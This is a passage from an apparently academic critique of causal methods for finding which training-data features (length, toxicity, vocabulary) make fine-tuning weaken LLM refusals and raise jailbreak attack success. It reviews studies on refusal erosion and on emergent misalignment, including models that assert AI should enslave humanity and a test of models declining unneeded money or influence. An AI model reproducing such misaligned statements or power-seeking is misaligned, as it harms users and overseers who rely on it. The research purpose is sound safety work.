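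Toxicity is the hardest feature to separate from harmfulness. In a model with the harmfulness label and one feature, the VIF is 2.3 for response length, 5.7 for response TTR, 21 for response toxicity and 42 for prompt toxicity. Mean prompt toxicity is nearly the same variable as the label, so it makes almost no sense to ask what effect it has in these data when harmfulness is held constant.

Response length is the feature on which the harmful and non-harmful datasets come closest to overlapping. Cybersecurity averages 105 tokens and LAT Harmful 123, but their ASRs are 21.7% and 42.5%. Even if ASR rose with length as steeply as it does between LAT Harmful and CB Harmful, 18 extra tokens would add only 1.4 points. Length alone could explain the remaining 19 points only if its effect jumped somewhere between 105 and 123 tokens, which is hard to believe. Response TTR can't be tested in a comparable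 way, because the gap between Cybersecurity and LAT Harmful is more than twice the gap between LAT Harmful and CB Harmful.

### Ridge, lasso and principal components

Statisticians have methods for models with more features than observations. Ridge regression finds slopes that fit the data while also keeping the sum of their squares small:

minimise Σ(ASR − prediction)² + λ·Σβ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the ranks of length and TTR, where only b − c = 7.7 is known, the smallest squares come from splitting the effect evenly, with slopes of about 3.8 and −3.8 before further shrinkage. Ridge regression would return this even split if length did all the damage, and also if vocabulary did. It can still predict well for new datasets in which the two features keep moving together.

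The lasso penalises the sum of the slopes' absolute values instead, which sets many slopes to zero. As the penalty weakens from a very high level, the first feature to enter is the one with the strongest ordinary correlation with the outcome. For the average ASR, that is response toxicity, with a correlation of 0.962 against 0.953 for prompt toxicity. For harmful compliance with plain requests, measured on the same six models, it is prompt toxicity, at 0.992 against 0.985 for response toxicity. A researcher using the lasso to find the feature that matters would therefore pick a different one depending on the test.

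Principal component analysis replaces the features with weighted sums that capture as much of their variation as possible. For the six significant features, the first component captures 78% of the variation and has a correlation of 0.97 with the harmfulness label. It therefore mostly reflects the fact that two of the datasets are harmful, which is already clear from reading a few examples. The analysis combines six overlapping features into one variable, but it cannot show which of the six would change the ASR if altered.

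### Adding datasets

Adding datasets of long harmless answers and short harmful ones would help separate the effect of length from that of harmful content. More long harmful answers or short harmless ones would only make the existing correlations look stronger.

Even two such datasets would help. Suppose one is harmless with a mean response length of 374 tokens, and the other is harmful with a mean of 45. The VIF for length in a model with the harmfulness label would fall from 2.3 to 1.04, and the harmless and harmful groups would overlap in length. If the long harmless dataset left the ASR near 20%, long responses would clearly not be enough to cause damage on their own. Two more datasets would still be far too few for a precise estimate, and they could differ in other features.

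Harmless datasets can vary more in their effect on harmful compliance than they did in the six-dataset study. Under the training recipe of Cao and colleagues, Alpaca and Dolly each raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points across the main models, and Code-Alpaca raised it by 15. With that much variation, researchers could usefully compare harmless datasets with each other, but task type would be a new confounder. The damaging datasets consist of general instructions, while the safer ones consist of specific tasks such as mathematics problems and exam questions. Task type affects how long an answer needs to be, as well as its vocabulary and format.

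How new the answers are to the model may also affect safety. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers to Dolly's questions made it safer after one pass, but slightly less safe than the original after several. Human-written answers did more damage, which they attribute to the newness of the content. A larger comparison would need to record such properties and include datasets in which they vary separately from length. It would also need to record the number of training steps and vary it separately from length.

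### Toxicity as a proxy

A defender of the six-dataset study can accept all this for toxicity. Nobody thinks rude words alone undo safety training, but toxicity scores are an easy way to detect harmful content, which does weaken it. Finding them near the top of the list might therefore count as a success. They work well for these six datasets, since any threshold on mean prompt toxicity between 0.0062 and 0.0292 separates the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The cybersecurity data has the highest mean of the harmless datasets because it describes malware attacks.

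This is a reasonable defence of toxicity as a warning sign. But the same threshold would flag LAT Harmful's prompts when they are paired with refusals, even though training on those refusals made Llama 3 more resistant to most attacks. Measuring the responses too might avoid that mistake. According to earlier work that Reddy and colleagues cite, toxicity filters also miss much of the harmless-looking data that weakens refusals. And if toxicity matters only as a sign of harmful content, its correlation with the ASR repeats a result that Qi and colleagues showed by experiment in 2023.

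The defence does not extend to length and vocabulary, which are poor signs of harmful content outside these six datasets. Legal opinions and programming tutorials, for example, are long and repeat many words. The claims about length and vocabulary therefore require these features to have an effect of their own, and only the comparison between LAT Harmful and CB Harmful still supports that. For prompt TTR and prompt sentiment, even that difference is in the opposite direction to the one claimed, because LAT Harmful has more varied and more negative prompts but a lower ASR.

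The difference between CB Harmful and LAT Harmful is in the expected direction for response length and response TTR, and there is a plausible reason. The two datasets have almost the same number of examples, but CB Harmful contains about 1.55 million tokens and LAT Harmful about 0.55 million. Each training step uses two examples, so longer answers give the model more harmful text to imitate per step. If this explanation is right, length matters because it increases the amount of harmful text, and it would have no effect in a dataset without any.

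Tests within harmless data do not support a general effect of length. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples of different lengths and found that the short ones sharply reduced the share of harmful requests it refused. They think short answers change the first few tokens of a response, where refusals begin. The resulting models could give only short answers, which limited the practical danger. Even so, a developer who shortened long, harmless answers because of the published correlation might make a model refuse less often.

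## Whether removing examples or mediation analysis fills the gap

Besides measuring correlations, Pandey and colleagues ran a deletion experiment, which they later replaced with a mediation analysis. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

### Deleting a fifth of the examples

The deletion experiment used the cybersecurity data and CB Harmful. For each of the six features with a significant correlation, Pandey and colleagues deleted the 20% of examples whose values they took, from the correlation, to be most harmful. They then trained Llama 3.1 on the rest and attacked it with PEZ.

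In principle, removing examples gives better evidence than any correlation between datasets, because the researchers changed the data, kept the starting model and training recipe the same, and measured the result. The examples are also removed individually, so the method directly tests what a company would do if it filtered its data.

The attack success rates (ASRs), converted into successes on 80 requests, were:

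| Examples deleted | Cybersecurity | CB Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 (22.5%) | 47 (58.8%) |
| By prompt sentiment | 17 (21.25%) | 40 (50.0%) |
| By response length | 17 (21.25%) | 43 (53.8%) |
| By each of the other four features | 17 (21.25%) | Smaller falls |

Pandey and colleagues reported these falls as percentages of the starting rate, which makes them look larger. The 5.56% fall for cybersecurity is one success in 18, and the 14.89% fall for prompt sentiment in CB Harmful is seven in 47.

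Each of the six deletions from the cybersecurity data reduced the number of requests on which PEZ succeeded from 18 to 17, the same number as against the original model before fine-tuning. The original model and the model trained on the full cybersecurity data differ only on copyright requests, where PEZ succeeded on three of 21 against the original and four against the fine-tuned model. The six identical results could mean that all six features matter, or that one borderline request fails after almost any change to the training.

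The largest fall in CB Harmful, from 47 to 40 requests, is 8.75 percentage points. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, its standard error is

√(0.5875 × 0.4125/80 + 0.5 × 0.5/80) ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 points. The fall is then 1.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.26.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because both models faced the same 80 requests. A paired test counts only the requests whose outcome changed. If seven attacks stopped working and none started, p is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. If 12 stopped and five started, p is 0.14. The totals are consistent with either case. Even 0.016 would miss the Bonferroni threshold for six deletions, which is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and none of these figures accounts for chance variation between training runs.

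Sentiment also stands out partly because it had the largest fall in ASR of the six deletions. Even if all six had the same true effect, independent sampling errors would on average put the lowest ASR about 7 points below the mean of the six.

### What a random deletion would show

The experiment has no model trained after deleting a random 20% of the examples, so nobody can tell whether a fall came from the feature or from deleting a fifth of the data. Reddy and colleagues included random deletion in their work on Tulu 3, where it changed the mean ASR by between −2.0 and +4.3 points, depending on the model. The fall for response length was four requests in 80, or 5 points.

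Deleting random examples would control for dataset size, but not for the mix of topics or other features. Deleting the longest responses, for example, probably raises the mean type-token ratio (TTR). Because training in this study stops at a fixed loss, its length could differ too. Pandey and colleagues were cautious about deleting examples based on a single feature.

The deletions also changed the features too little for a fair test. Responses in CB Harmful average 374 tokens, with a standard deviation of 93.5. If the lengths are roughly normal, deleting the longest fifth lowers the mean only to about 341, still almost three times the mean in LAT Harmful. If length alone explained why PEZ succeeds more often after training on CB Harmful than on LAT Harmful, each 100 tokens would add 6.5 points to the ASR. The deletion should then lower the ASR by about 2 points, or fewer than two of the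 80 requests, which the test could easily miss. The observed fall of four requests therefore neither supports nor refutes an effect of length.

The result for prompt sentiment has a further problem because Pandey and colleagues misread the sign of this correlation in the first version. The largest fall may therefore have come from deleting the most positive prompts, when the correlation across datasets would predict a rise.

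So the experiment adds very little to the correlations, although its design is the right one to build on. Its one practical finding is that filtering a harmful dataset by a single text feature left most of the damage in place. After every deletion from CB Harmful, the attack still succeeded on at least half of the requests, compared with 21.3% for the original model.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

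Evidence about how a cause works can make a causal claim more convincing. The claim that smoking causes cancer, for example, is easier to believe once chemists find carcinogens in the smoke. Similarly, if toxic prompts change a model's activations, and those changes weaken its refusals, toxicity seems less likely to be merely correlated with weaker refusals.

The intermediate variable, called the mediator, is here the drift in the model's activations. Pandey and colleagues saved each model every 50 training steps and compared its activations h with those of the previous save:

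drift = 1 − cos(hₜ, hₜ₋₅₀).

The drift is 0 if the activations still point in the same direction and grows as their direction changes. The outcome is the embedding attack's ASR on the same saved models, not the ASR of the three main attacks.

Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, describe the standard method. For a feature T, a mediator M and an outcome Y, it fits three regressions (leaving out intercepts and other variables):

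Y = c·T
M = a·T
Y = c′·T + b·M

The total effect is c. The direct effect, c′, is the effect of the feature when the mediator stays the same. The indirect effect is the product a·b, because the feature changes the mediator, which then changes the outcome. In linear regressions, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so c = c′ + a·b. These coefficients measure effects only if the assumptions discussed below hold, and otherwise they only describe correlations.

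The published results are:

| Feature | Indirect effect (p) | Direct effect (p) | Total effect (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.06 (0.92) | 0.88 (0.047) |
| Prompt length | −0.60 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.71) | −0.72 (0.043) |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 (0.18) | −0.01 (0.98) | −0.60 (0.047) |
| Prompt TTR | 0.68 (0.12) | −0.03 (0.92) | 0.64 (0.047) |
| Response toxicity | 0.10 (<0.0002) | 0.84 (0.59) | 0.94 (0.039) |
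| Response TTR | −0.89 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.79) | −0.77 (0.045) |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that prompt toxicity acts mainly by increasing drift, that response toxicity acts directly, and that varied vocabulary in responses may make models more robust.

The table omits response length, which had one of the two strongest correlations with the main ASR, but includes prompt length, whose correlation was not significant. The mediation analysis therefore does not support the claim about response length.

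### What the p-values test

Saving ten models from each of six runs gives 60 pairs of drift and ASR, but these are not 60 independent observations. The model at step 100 is the model at step 50 after 50 more steps of training, so anything unusual about the earlier model is likely to persist in the later one. Each run also has only one value of the feature, so analysing the 60 pairs as if they came from 60 separate datasets would be pseudoreplication.

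Pandey and colleagues seem to have avoided this mistake by averaging over each run. Their published values give six averages each for drift and ASR. Regressions on these averages, with all variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, reproduce the published indirect effect of prompt toxicity (0.82), its direct effect (0.06) and the p-value for the direct effect (0.922). The analysis therefore has six observations, and the regression that estimates the direct effect fits three parameters to them.

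The same reconstruction suggests that two of the three p-value columns test something other than their labels indicate. The p-value for the indirect effect matches a test of a alone, the correlation between the feature and drift. It does not test b, the link from drift to the ASR. This explains why the smallest indirect effect in the table, 0.10 for response toxicity, has the smallest p-value.

The p-value given for the total effect matches a test of whether the feature and drift together predict the ASR. With two predictors and six observations, that p-value is

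(1 − R²)^(3/2),

where R² is the share of the variance in the ASR that the two explain. Drift alone explains 87.0%, which gives 0.0468. Adding a second predictor can't lower R², so every possible feature gives a p-value of 0.0468 or less. Even the number of letters in each dataset's name would have passed. One preprint of the study mentions total p-values below 0.05 for all the features in support of "a causal link". The published version leaves that sentence out.

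An ordinary test of the total effects, again with six datasets, gives p = 0.005 for response toxicity and 0.02 for prompt toxicity. The p-values for the other four features range from 0.07 to 0.21. For an indirect effect, the link from the feature to drift and the link from drift to the ASR should both be distinguishable from zero, and no feature has both at the 5% level. Prompt toxicity, for example, correlates strongly with drift, but once the regression includes prompt toxicity, the link from drift to the ASR has a p-value of about 0.25.

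The direct effect of response toxicity, 0.84, is the largest in the table, but its p-value is 0.59. Response toxicity and drift have a correlation of about 0.99 across the six datasets, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. The standard error is about 1.4, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.6 to 5.3, so the data are consistent with a large direct effect in either direction or none at all. They don't support the claim that prompt toxicity acts through drift while response toxicity doesn't.

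The result for response length is even stranger. In the same regressions, length has an estimated total effect of 0.68 (p = 0.14), the sum of an indirect effect of 1.18 and a direct effect of −0.50. Taken literally, these estimates mean that longer responses would make a model safer if they didn't also cause drift.

### The assumptions

More datasets would solve the problem of precision, but a causal reading also requires assumptions that no amount of data can guarantee. Rijnhart and colleagues list four:

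1. Nothing unmeasured influences both the feature and the outcome.
2. Nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome.
3. Nothing unmeasured influences both the feature and the mediator.
4. No confounder of the mediator and the outcome is itself affected by the feature.

If researchers assign the feature at random, the first and third assumptions hold by design, but the second doesn't because the mediator isn't randomly assigned. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* notes that the second assumption usually fails for this reason.

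Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, illustrate this with an experiment on 136 students. Each student watched one of two news reports, chosen at random, that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether the reports changed tolerance for the Klan by changing how much students cared about public order. But conservative students may care more about public order, and some may also have more sympathy for groups like the Klan. Political ideology could then link the mediator to the outcome, even though the reports were assigned at random.

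The six-dataset study randomised neither the feature nor the drift. Compliant answers to harmful requests, the confounder from the previous section, could violate the first three assumptions at once, because they accompany toxic prompts, plausibly change activations more than engineering questions do, and weaken refusals.

The fourth assumption would probably fail even in a randomised experiment. Fine-tuning affects a model only by changing its weights, which determine both its activations and its answers. If toxic prompts change the weights more, those larger changes can increase the drift and the ASR separately. Drift would then be a side effect of heavy training rather than a cause of the higher ASR.

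Imai and colleagues prove that their version of these assumptions is enough to identify the indirect effect, but add that nobody can test these assumptions directly, even in a randomised experiment. They therefore consider a sensitivity analysis essential, which calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder of the mediator and the outcome would have to be to change the conclusion. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* also describes such analyses as best practice. Pandey and colleagues don't report one. The estimated indirect effect of prompt toxicity falls to zero if a confounder creates a correlation of 0.64 between the variation in drift and the variation in ASR that toxicity doesn't explain.

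### A diagram without a confounder

Pandey and colleagues base their analysis on a causal diagram with three variables. Arrows run from the feature to drift, from drift to the ASR, and from the feature to the ASR. The diagram has no fourth variable that might influence the others.

The data could not have shown that the diagram was missing something. Three variables have three correlations, and the diagram has three arrows with one coefficient each, so some set of coefficients reproduces any three correlations exactly, whether or not the arrows represent real effects.

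Suppose, for instance, that harmful content correlates at 0.9 with the feature, with drift and with the ASR, and that these three have no effect on each other. Any two of them then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A mediation analysis that leaves harmful content out gives

a = 0.81
b = c′ = (0.81 − 0.81²) / (1 − 0.81²) ≈ 0.45.

Mediation analysis would give a total effect of 0.81, of which 0.36 passes through drift and 0.45 is direct. The true values are all zero. With thousands of datasets, the same wrong estimates would have tiny p-values.

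The actual data closely resemble this example. Replacing the feature with a label that is 1 for the two harmful datasets and 0 for the others gives a total "effect" of 0.90, of which 0.71 passes through drift. Only response toxicity has a larger total effect. The analysis therefore can't distinguish the effect of toxic wording, or of any other feature, from the fact that two of the datasets are harmful.

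### Drift and the order of events

A mediator must change before the outcome does. Pandey and colleagues averaged over the whole run, which lost that order, so drift between steps 450 and 500 counts as a possible cause of the ASR at step 50. Their per-step values keep the order but show little sign that drift comes first.

With CB Harmful, the ASR of the embedding attack peaked at 71.3% by step 50, but the largest drift came between steps 50 and 100. With LAT Harmful, the largest drift came between steps 100 and 200, while the ASR fell from 67.5% to 65.0%. At the end of training, drift was about 24 times as large with Alpaca as with either harmful dataset, but Alpaca had the lower ASR. Each ASR comes from a single test with a standard error of about 5 points, so these comparisons are weak evidence against drift as a mediator. They are the study's only evidence about timing.

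The mediation analysis adds to the correlations by showing that, across the six datasets, mean drift has a correlation of 0.93 with the mean ASR of the embedding attack. Drift might be a useful warning sign during training, when a developer can still stop the run. To show that drift weakens safety, researchers would have to limit it while training on the same data and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

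## Experiments that change one property at a time

The most direct way to find out whether long responses weaken safety is to write a short and a long version of the same dataset and train the same model on each. Medical researchers often can't run the equivalent experiment on patients, so epidemiologists describe in detail the experiment they would have liked to run and judge a study by how closely it matches. Fine-tuning researchers can use the same method to work out what their experiment needs, and they can then run it.

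### The target trial

*Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) treats a causal analysis of a large database as an attempt to imitate a randomised experiment, called the target trial. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) divides this into writing the protocol of the trial that would answer the question and then imitating that trial with the available data. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* lists seven components for the protocol. Its example uses a Swedish registry to compare two kinds of blood-pressure drug in patients with advanced kidney disease.

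For response length, the protocol might look like this:

| Component | Target trial | Six-dataset study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Question-and-answer datasets from a stated list | Six datasets chosen for relevance and availability |
| Treatment strategies | Written rules for making a short and a long version | Datasets as published |
| Assignment | Every dataset gets both versions | Length came with the dataset |
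| Start and end | Same original model, fixed amount of training | Same original model, training until the loss reached 1.3 |
| Outcome | One attack success rate (ASR), with fixed requests, attack and judge | ASRs from several attacks |
| Causal contrast | ASR after the long version minus ASR after the short one | Correlation across datasets |
| Analysis plan | One test, chosen before training | Thirteen features, tested one at a time |

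The largest gap is in the treatment strategies. A registry contains similar patients who took different drugs, so an analyst can look for fair comparisons, but the six datasets include no long version of the legal data and no short version of CB Harmful.

Making both versions of every dataset also removes the main source of error in dataset comparisons. In the earlier statistical model, uⱼ represents everything else about dataset j that affects ASR on every fine-tuned model. Both versions share uⱼ, so subtracting one version's ASR from the other's cancels it.

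### Same questions, different answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA and storing the weights at low precision, weaken safety regardless of the data. They trained a model on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. Harmfulness rose much less than when they trained it on the original answers, so the mechanics alone did little damage.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model samples answers y to a prompt x from its own probabilities p, the average gradient at the start of training is

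Σ p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. On average, its own answers push the weights in no direction at all. They are therefore a good placebo for the training process, though not a control for any single property of the text.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made a narrower change, varying the share of harmful answers in medical training data from 0% to 100%. Kaplan used the same 6,000 questions, number of examples and amount of training throughout. Each question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of 35 harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after training on correct advice only, and 62.3% after training on harmful advice only.

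The effect of harmful advice should be measured against a model trained on the harmless version, because training on correct advice can also lower refusals. Compared with the original model, refusals fell by 24.8 points after training on harmful advice and by 8.5 points after training on correct advice, which leaves 16.3 points for the harmful content. With so few requests, the 8.5 points could be noise, but correct advice clearly lowered refusals in other settings, by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in the Qwen model when it answered without reasoning first.

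A protocol has to specify whether reasoning is on or off, because this strongly affects the outcome. One of Kaplan's tests measured how often a model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. With reasoning off, this rate was 30.4 points lower after training on 75% harmful advice than after training on correct advice. With reasoning on, it was 1.2 points lower, a difference well within the noise.

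Kaplan also compared risky and prudent financial advice that answered the same 6,000 questions and was matched in length and tone. On the same test, Llama scored 41 points lower after training on the risky advice. Length and tone are therefore unlikely to explain a gap that large. The difference in who wrote the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the risky answers came from a published dataset while another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the prudent ones.

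### Same answers, different questions

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known control of this kind, using insecure computer code. Models trained to write such code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while models trained on secure code did not. In a third version, the user in the training examples asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes, and Kaplan recounts that the same code then had little effect.

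The teaching version is a more informative control than secure code, which may differ from insecure code in length, vocabulary and complexity, any of which could matter. The teaching version changes only the request and keeps the same training answers, so no feature of those answers can be sufficient to cause the misalignment. But the result concerns odd answers to ordinary questions, not attack success. Kaplan also points out that the evaluation's eight questions count as only eight independent observations, however many replies the researchers collect.

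In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to refusals. They argue that fine-tuning weakens safety when it teaches a model to answer requests it would have refused, even harmless ones. To test this, they reworded harmless Alpaca instructions so that the original model tended to refuse them, and kept the harmless answers.

One experiment compared four versions of the same 100 examples. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After 250 steps of training on each version, the model's average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the unaltered instructions. Response length, vocabulary and toxicity were identical throughout. Each version had only one training run, so the small difference between the middle two may be due to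 chance.

A second experiment varied two things: how strongly the researchers altered the instructions, and whether a simple surface pattern marked the alteration. The ASRs on 520 harmful requests, measured as the share of answers without a refusal phrase, included these:

| | Weaker alteration | Stronger alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 9% | 5% |
| No simple pattern | 11% | 69% |

Wang, Hu and colleagues think that a simple pattern lets the model learn a narrow rule about when to answer, which leaves its other refusals intact. Each cell again had one run, but the 64-point gap is far larger than the differences between seeds reported elsewhere.

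The table also shows that changing one property at a time can mislead. From the top left cell, strengthening the alteration alone lowers the ASR by 4 points, and removing the pattern alone raises it by 2. Someone who tested each change separately would conclude that neither matters, but making both changes raises the ASR by 60 points.

### Same content, different tone

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot messages from 1,617 conversations with people, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. On questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as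 the originals did.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, to 7.0 points. But the training affects answer length, so this adjustment requires the same untestable assumptions as a mediation analysis.

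Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree with the conclusion. They rebuilt a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version with unrewritten messages. Models trained on the unrewritten messages declined at least as much as the warm ones, so Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the mismatch between the long training conversations and the single-question tests.

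They also measured the share of safe responses to 700 prompts:

| Model | Before training | Unrewritten messages | Warm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 89% | 86% |

Warmth changed the share by −5, +2 and −3 points relative to the unrewritten messages. Sampling error alone is about 2 points for each difference, so these results show no consistent effect of tone on safety.

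The two groups may disagree partly because they used different controls. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote both their warm and their cold messages, whereas Shi and colleagues did not rewrite their control messages. In the newer experiment, Llama solved 39% of school mathematics problems before training, 25% after training on the unrewritten messages and 41% after training on the warm ones. Warmth seems unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the rewriting probably improved the messages in some other way. A neutral rewrite would have shown how much.

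### Why text resists clean changes

A doctor can change the dose of a drug without changing the colour of the pill. Nobody can change the length of an answer without changing its words. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call properties such as length or tone latent treatments, because a researcher can manipulate them only by manipulating the text. They write the outcome as Y(Z, B), where Z is the property of interest and B is everything else in the text that affects the result. The average effect of the property is

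Σ (E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)]) · Pr(B = b),

where the sum runs over the possible values b of everything else. Each term compares texts that differ in Z and agree in B. Random assignment of texts doesn't guarantee such a comparison. If the long texts are also more detailed, the experiment measures the two effects together, which Fong and Grimmer call aliasing. To avoid it, the other properties that changed must either have no effect or be unrelated to Z.

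In 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals, Fong and Grimmer found a risk of aliasing in 66%. Almost all of the experiments (97%) used a single text for each condition, so their results might depend on peculiarities of that text. As an example of properties that occur together, *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) notes that angry reviews use profane language. A researcher who removes the profanity probably makes the review less angry as well.

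Length has a further problem, because there are several ways to change it. Take a short answer to a question about soup:

| Answer | Words | Type-token ratio (TTR) |
|---|---|---|
| Fry onions, add stock and simmer. | 6 | 1.00 |
| First of all, fry the onions. After that, add the stock. After that, simmer the soup. | 16 | 0.75 |
| Fry two onions in butter for ten minutes, add a litre of stock and simmer for half an hour. | 19 | 0.95 |

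The second answer is longer than the first but adds no useful information, and its vocabulary is more repetitive. The third adds quantities and times, with vocabulary almost as varied as the first's. Shortening the third answer to six words would remove most of its useful information.

Hernán and VanderWeele, in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), discuss treatments with many possible implementations. Their example is the prevention of obesity, which might mean diet, exercise or surgery, each with its own effect on health. "Longer responses" is a compound treatment of the same kind. Its effect is an average over the ways of lengthening:

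effect of length = Σ (share of version v) · (effect of version v).

Suppose added detail raises the ASR by 6 points and padding lowers it by 2. If a researcher's rewriting model uses each half the time, the researcher will measure a 2-point rise. A company whose staff only pad their answers would see a 2-point fall. Both results are correct, but the researcher's does not apply to the company because their data contain different mixtures of versions. A useful protocol therefore names the version, for example "add steps and quantities" or "restate each sentence".

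### Placebo rewrites and other checks

Language models make it easy to rewrite text, but they also make changes that weren't requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied which properties of a text raise its score from a reward model, which scores answers during training. In one test, they added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening letter. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a penalty for starting with a vowel.

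The remedy is to rewrite the text twice, first changing the property and then changing it back. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly shows that beginning with a vowel has no effect on the score. Across several leading reward models, ordinary comparisons of long and short answers estimated a much larger effect of length than this method did.

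The method assumes that the unrequested changes are the same in both directions. This is plausible for spelling but doubtful for length, since shortening deletes facts that lengthening can't restore. One solution is to extract a list of facts from each answer and have the rewriting model produce both versions from that list. The two versions then differ only in wordiness. A separate version with extra facts could test the effect of detail.

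A placebo rewrite adds another control. The same model rewrites each answer without changing its length, and the researcher trains on the result. If the placebo version changes the ASR as much as the long version does, the cause is the rewriting, not the added length.

Before any training, researchers can check what else changed. They can recompute all thirteen features from the six-dataset study for each version, measuring TTR over a fixed number of words. They can also run the model to measure its loss on each answer, because Fraser and colleagues found that newness matters, and how often it refuses the prompts. They also need to compare the prompts exactly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports doing this for two files of 4,986 and 5,000 examples from the same source, which shared 4,961 prompts.

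If a check finds an unwanted difference, statistical adjustment for it will be weak with only ten or so datasets. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each condition, constructed so that other properties vary independently of the treatment. For fine-tuning, this could mean creating each version with several rewriting models and several instructions. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose generating the texts with a language model and using its internal representations of them to adjust for other differences.

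Some experiments on safety training already control for length. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training answers that state a refusal with answers that only explain the reason. Models trained on reasons alone were less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The reasons were longer than the refusals, so the researchers shortened the reasons to one sentence and repeated the training in four model families. Most of the advantage remained, so length was not the main explanation.

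The judge also needs a control for length, because a model trained on long answers will probably write long answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* describes a suitable one: the same judge scores a short refusal and a longer version that adds no content. If the scores differ, length is affecting them.

### Ten datasets in two lengths

None of these experiments measured how attack success changes when harmless training answers vary in length but not in content. One reasonable way to test this would be to make a short-answer and a long-answer version of each of ten harmless datasets, then train on each version with three seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

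An experiment that varies answer length should also control the amount of training. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 questions, with answers averaging 50 tokens in the short version and 200 in the long one. One pass through each would train the model on four times as much response text in the long version. Four passes through the short version and one through the long version equalise the response tokens at 200,000. With 32 short or 8 long examples per step, both runs also take 125 steps. However, the model then sees each short answer four times and each long answer only once. A third run, with one pass through the short answers, would show whether the repetition matters.

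For each dataset, the researcher subtracts the average ASR of the short version from that of the long version. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between datasets, σ the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, m the number of seeds and K the number of datasets. The average difference has a standard error of

√((τ² + 2σ²/m) / K).

With τ = 4 points, σ = 5, m = 3 and K = 10, the standard error is √((16 + 2·25/3)/10) ≈ 1.8 points. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the standard error, a rule that Kaplan also uses, so the design can detect an effect of about 5 points. The detectable effect rises to 5.7 points with a t-test, which accounts for how roughly ten differences estimate their own spread.

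Both standard deviations, σ and τ, are assumptions. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the typical gap between seeds corresponds to a σ of about 3, but σ was about 12 for Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca. If the higher value were typical, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the smallest detectable effect would be more than 9. The value of σ also has to include sampling error from testing. For an ASR near 30%, this error is about 5 points with 80 requests and about 2 with 400, although using the same requests for both versions cancels part of it. Nobody has measured τ for response length, so a pilot study with a few datasets would be worthwhile.

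Here too, extra datasets improve precision more than extra seeds. Thirty datasets with one seed per version take 60 runs and give a standard error of 1.5 points. Ten datasets need ten seeds per version, or 200 runs, for about the same precision.

The training recipe matters as much as the number of runs. In the six-dataset study, harmless data raised the average ASR by at most 2.9 points, so this design could not detect even a change that doubled or eliminated that increase. Cao and colleagues trained more heavily, and general instruction data added about 15 to 22 points, so an effect of length could be large enough to detect.

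A null result would also be informative. If the average difference were zero, the 90% confidence interval would run from about −3.3 to 3.3 points. The researcher could then report that lengthening answers in this way changes the ASR by less than about 3.3 points on average, which is more useful than reporting a p-value above 0.05.

### Crossing length with harmful content

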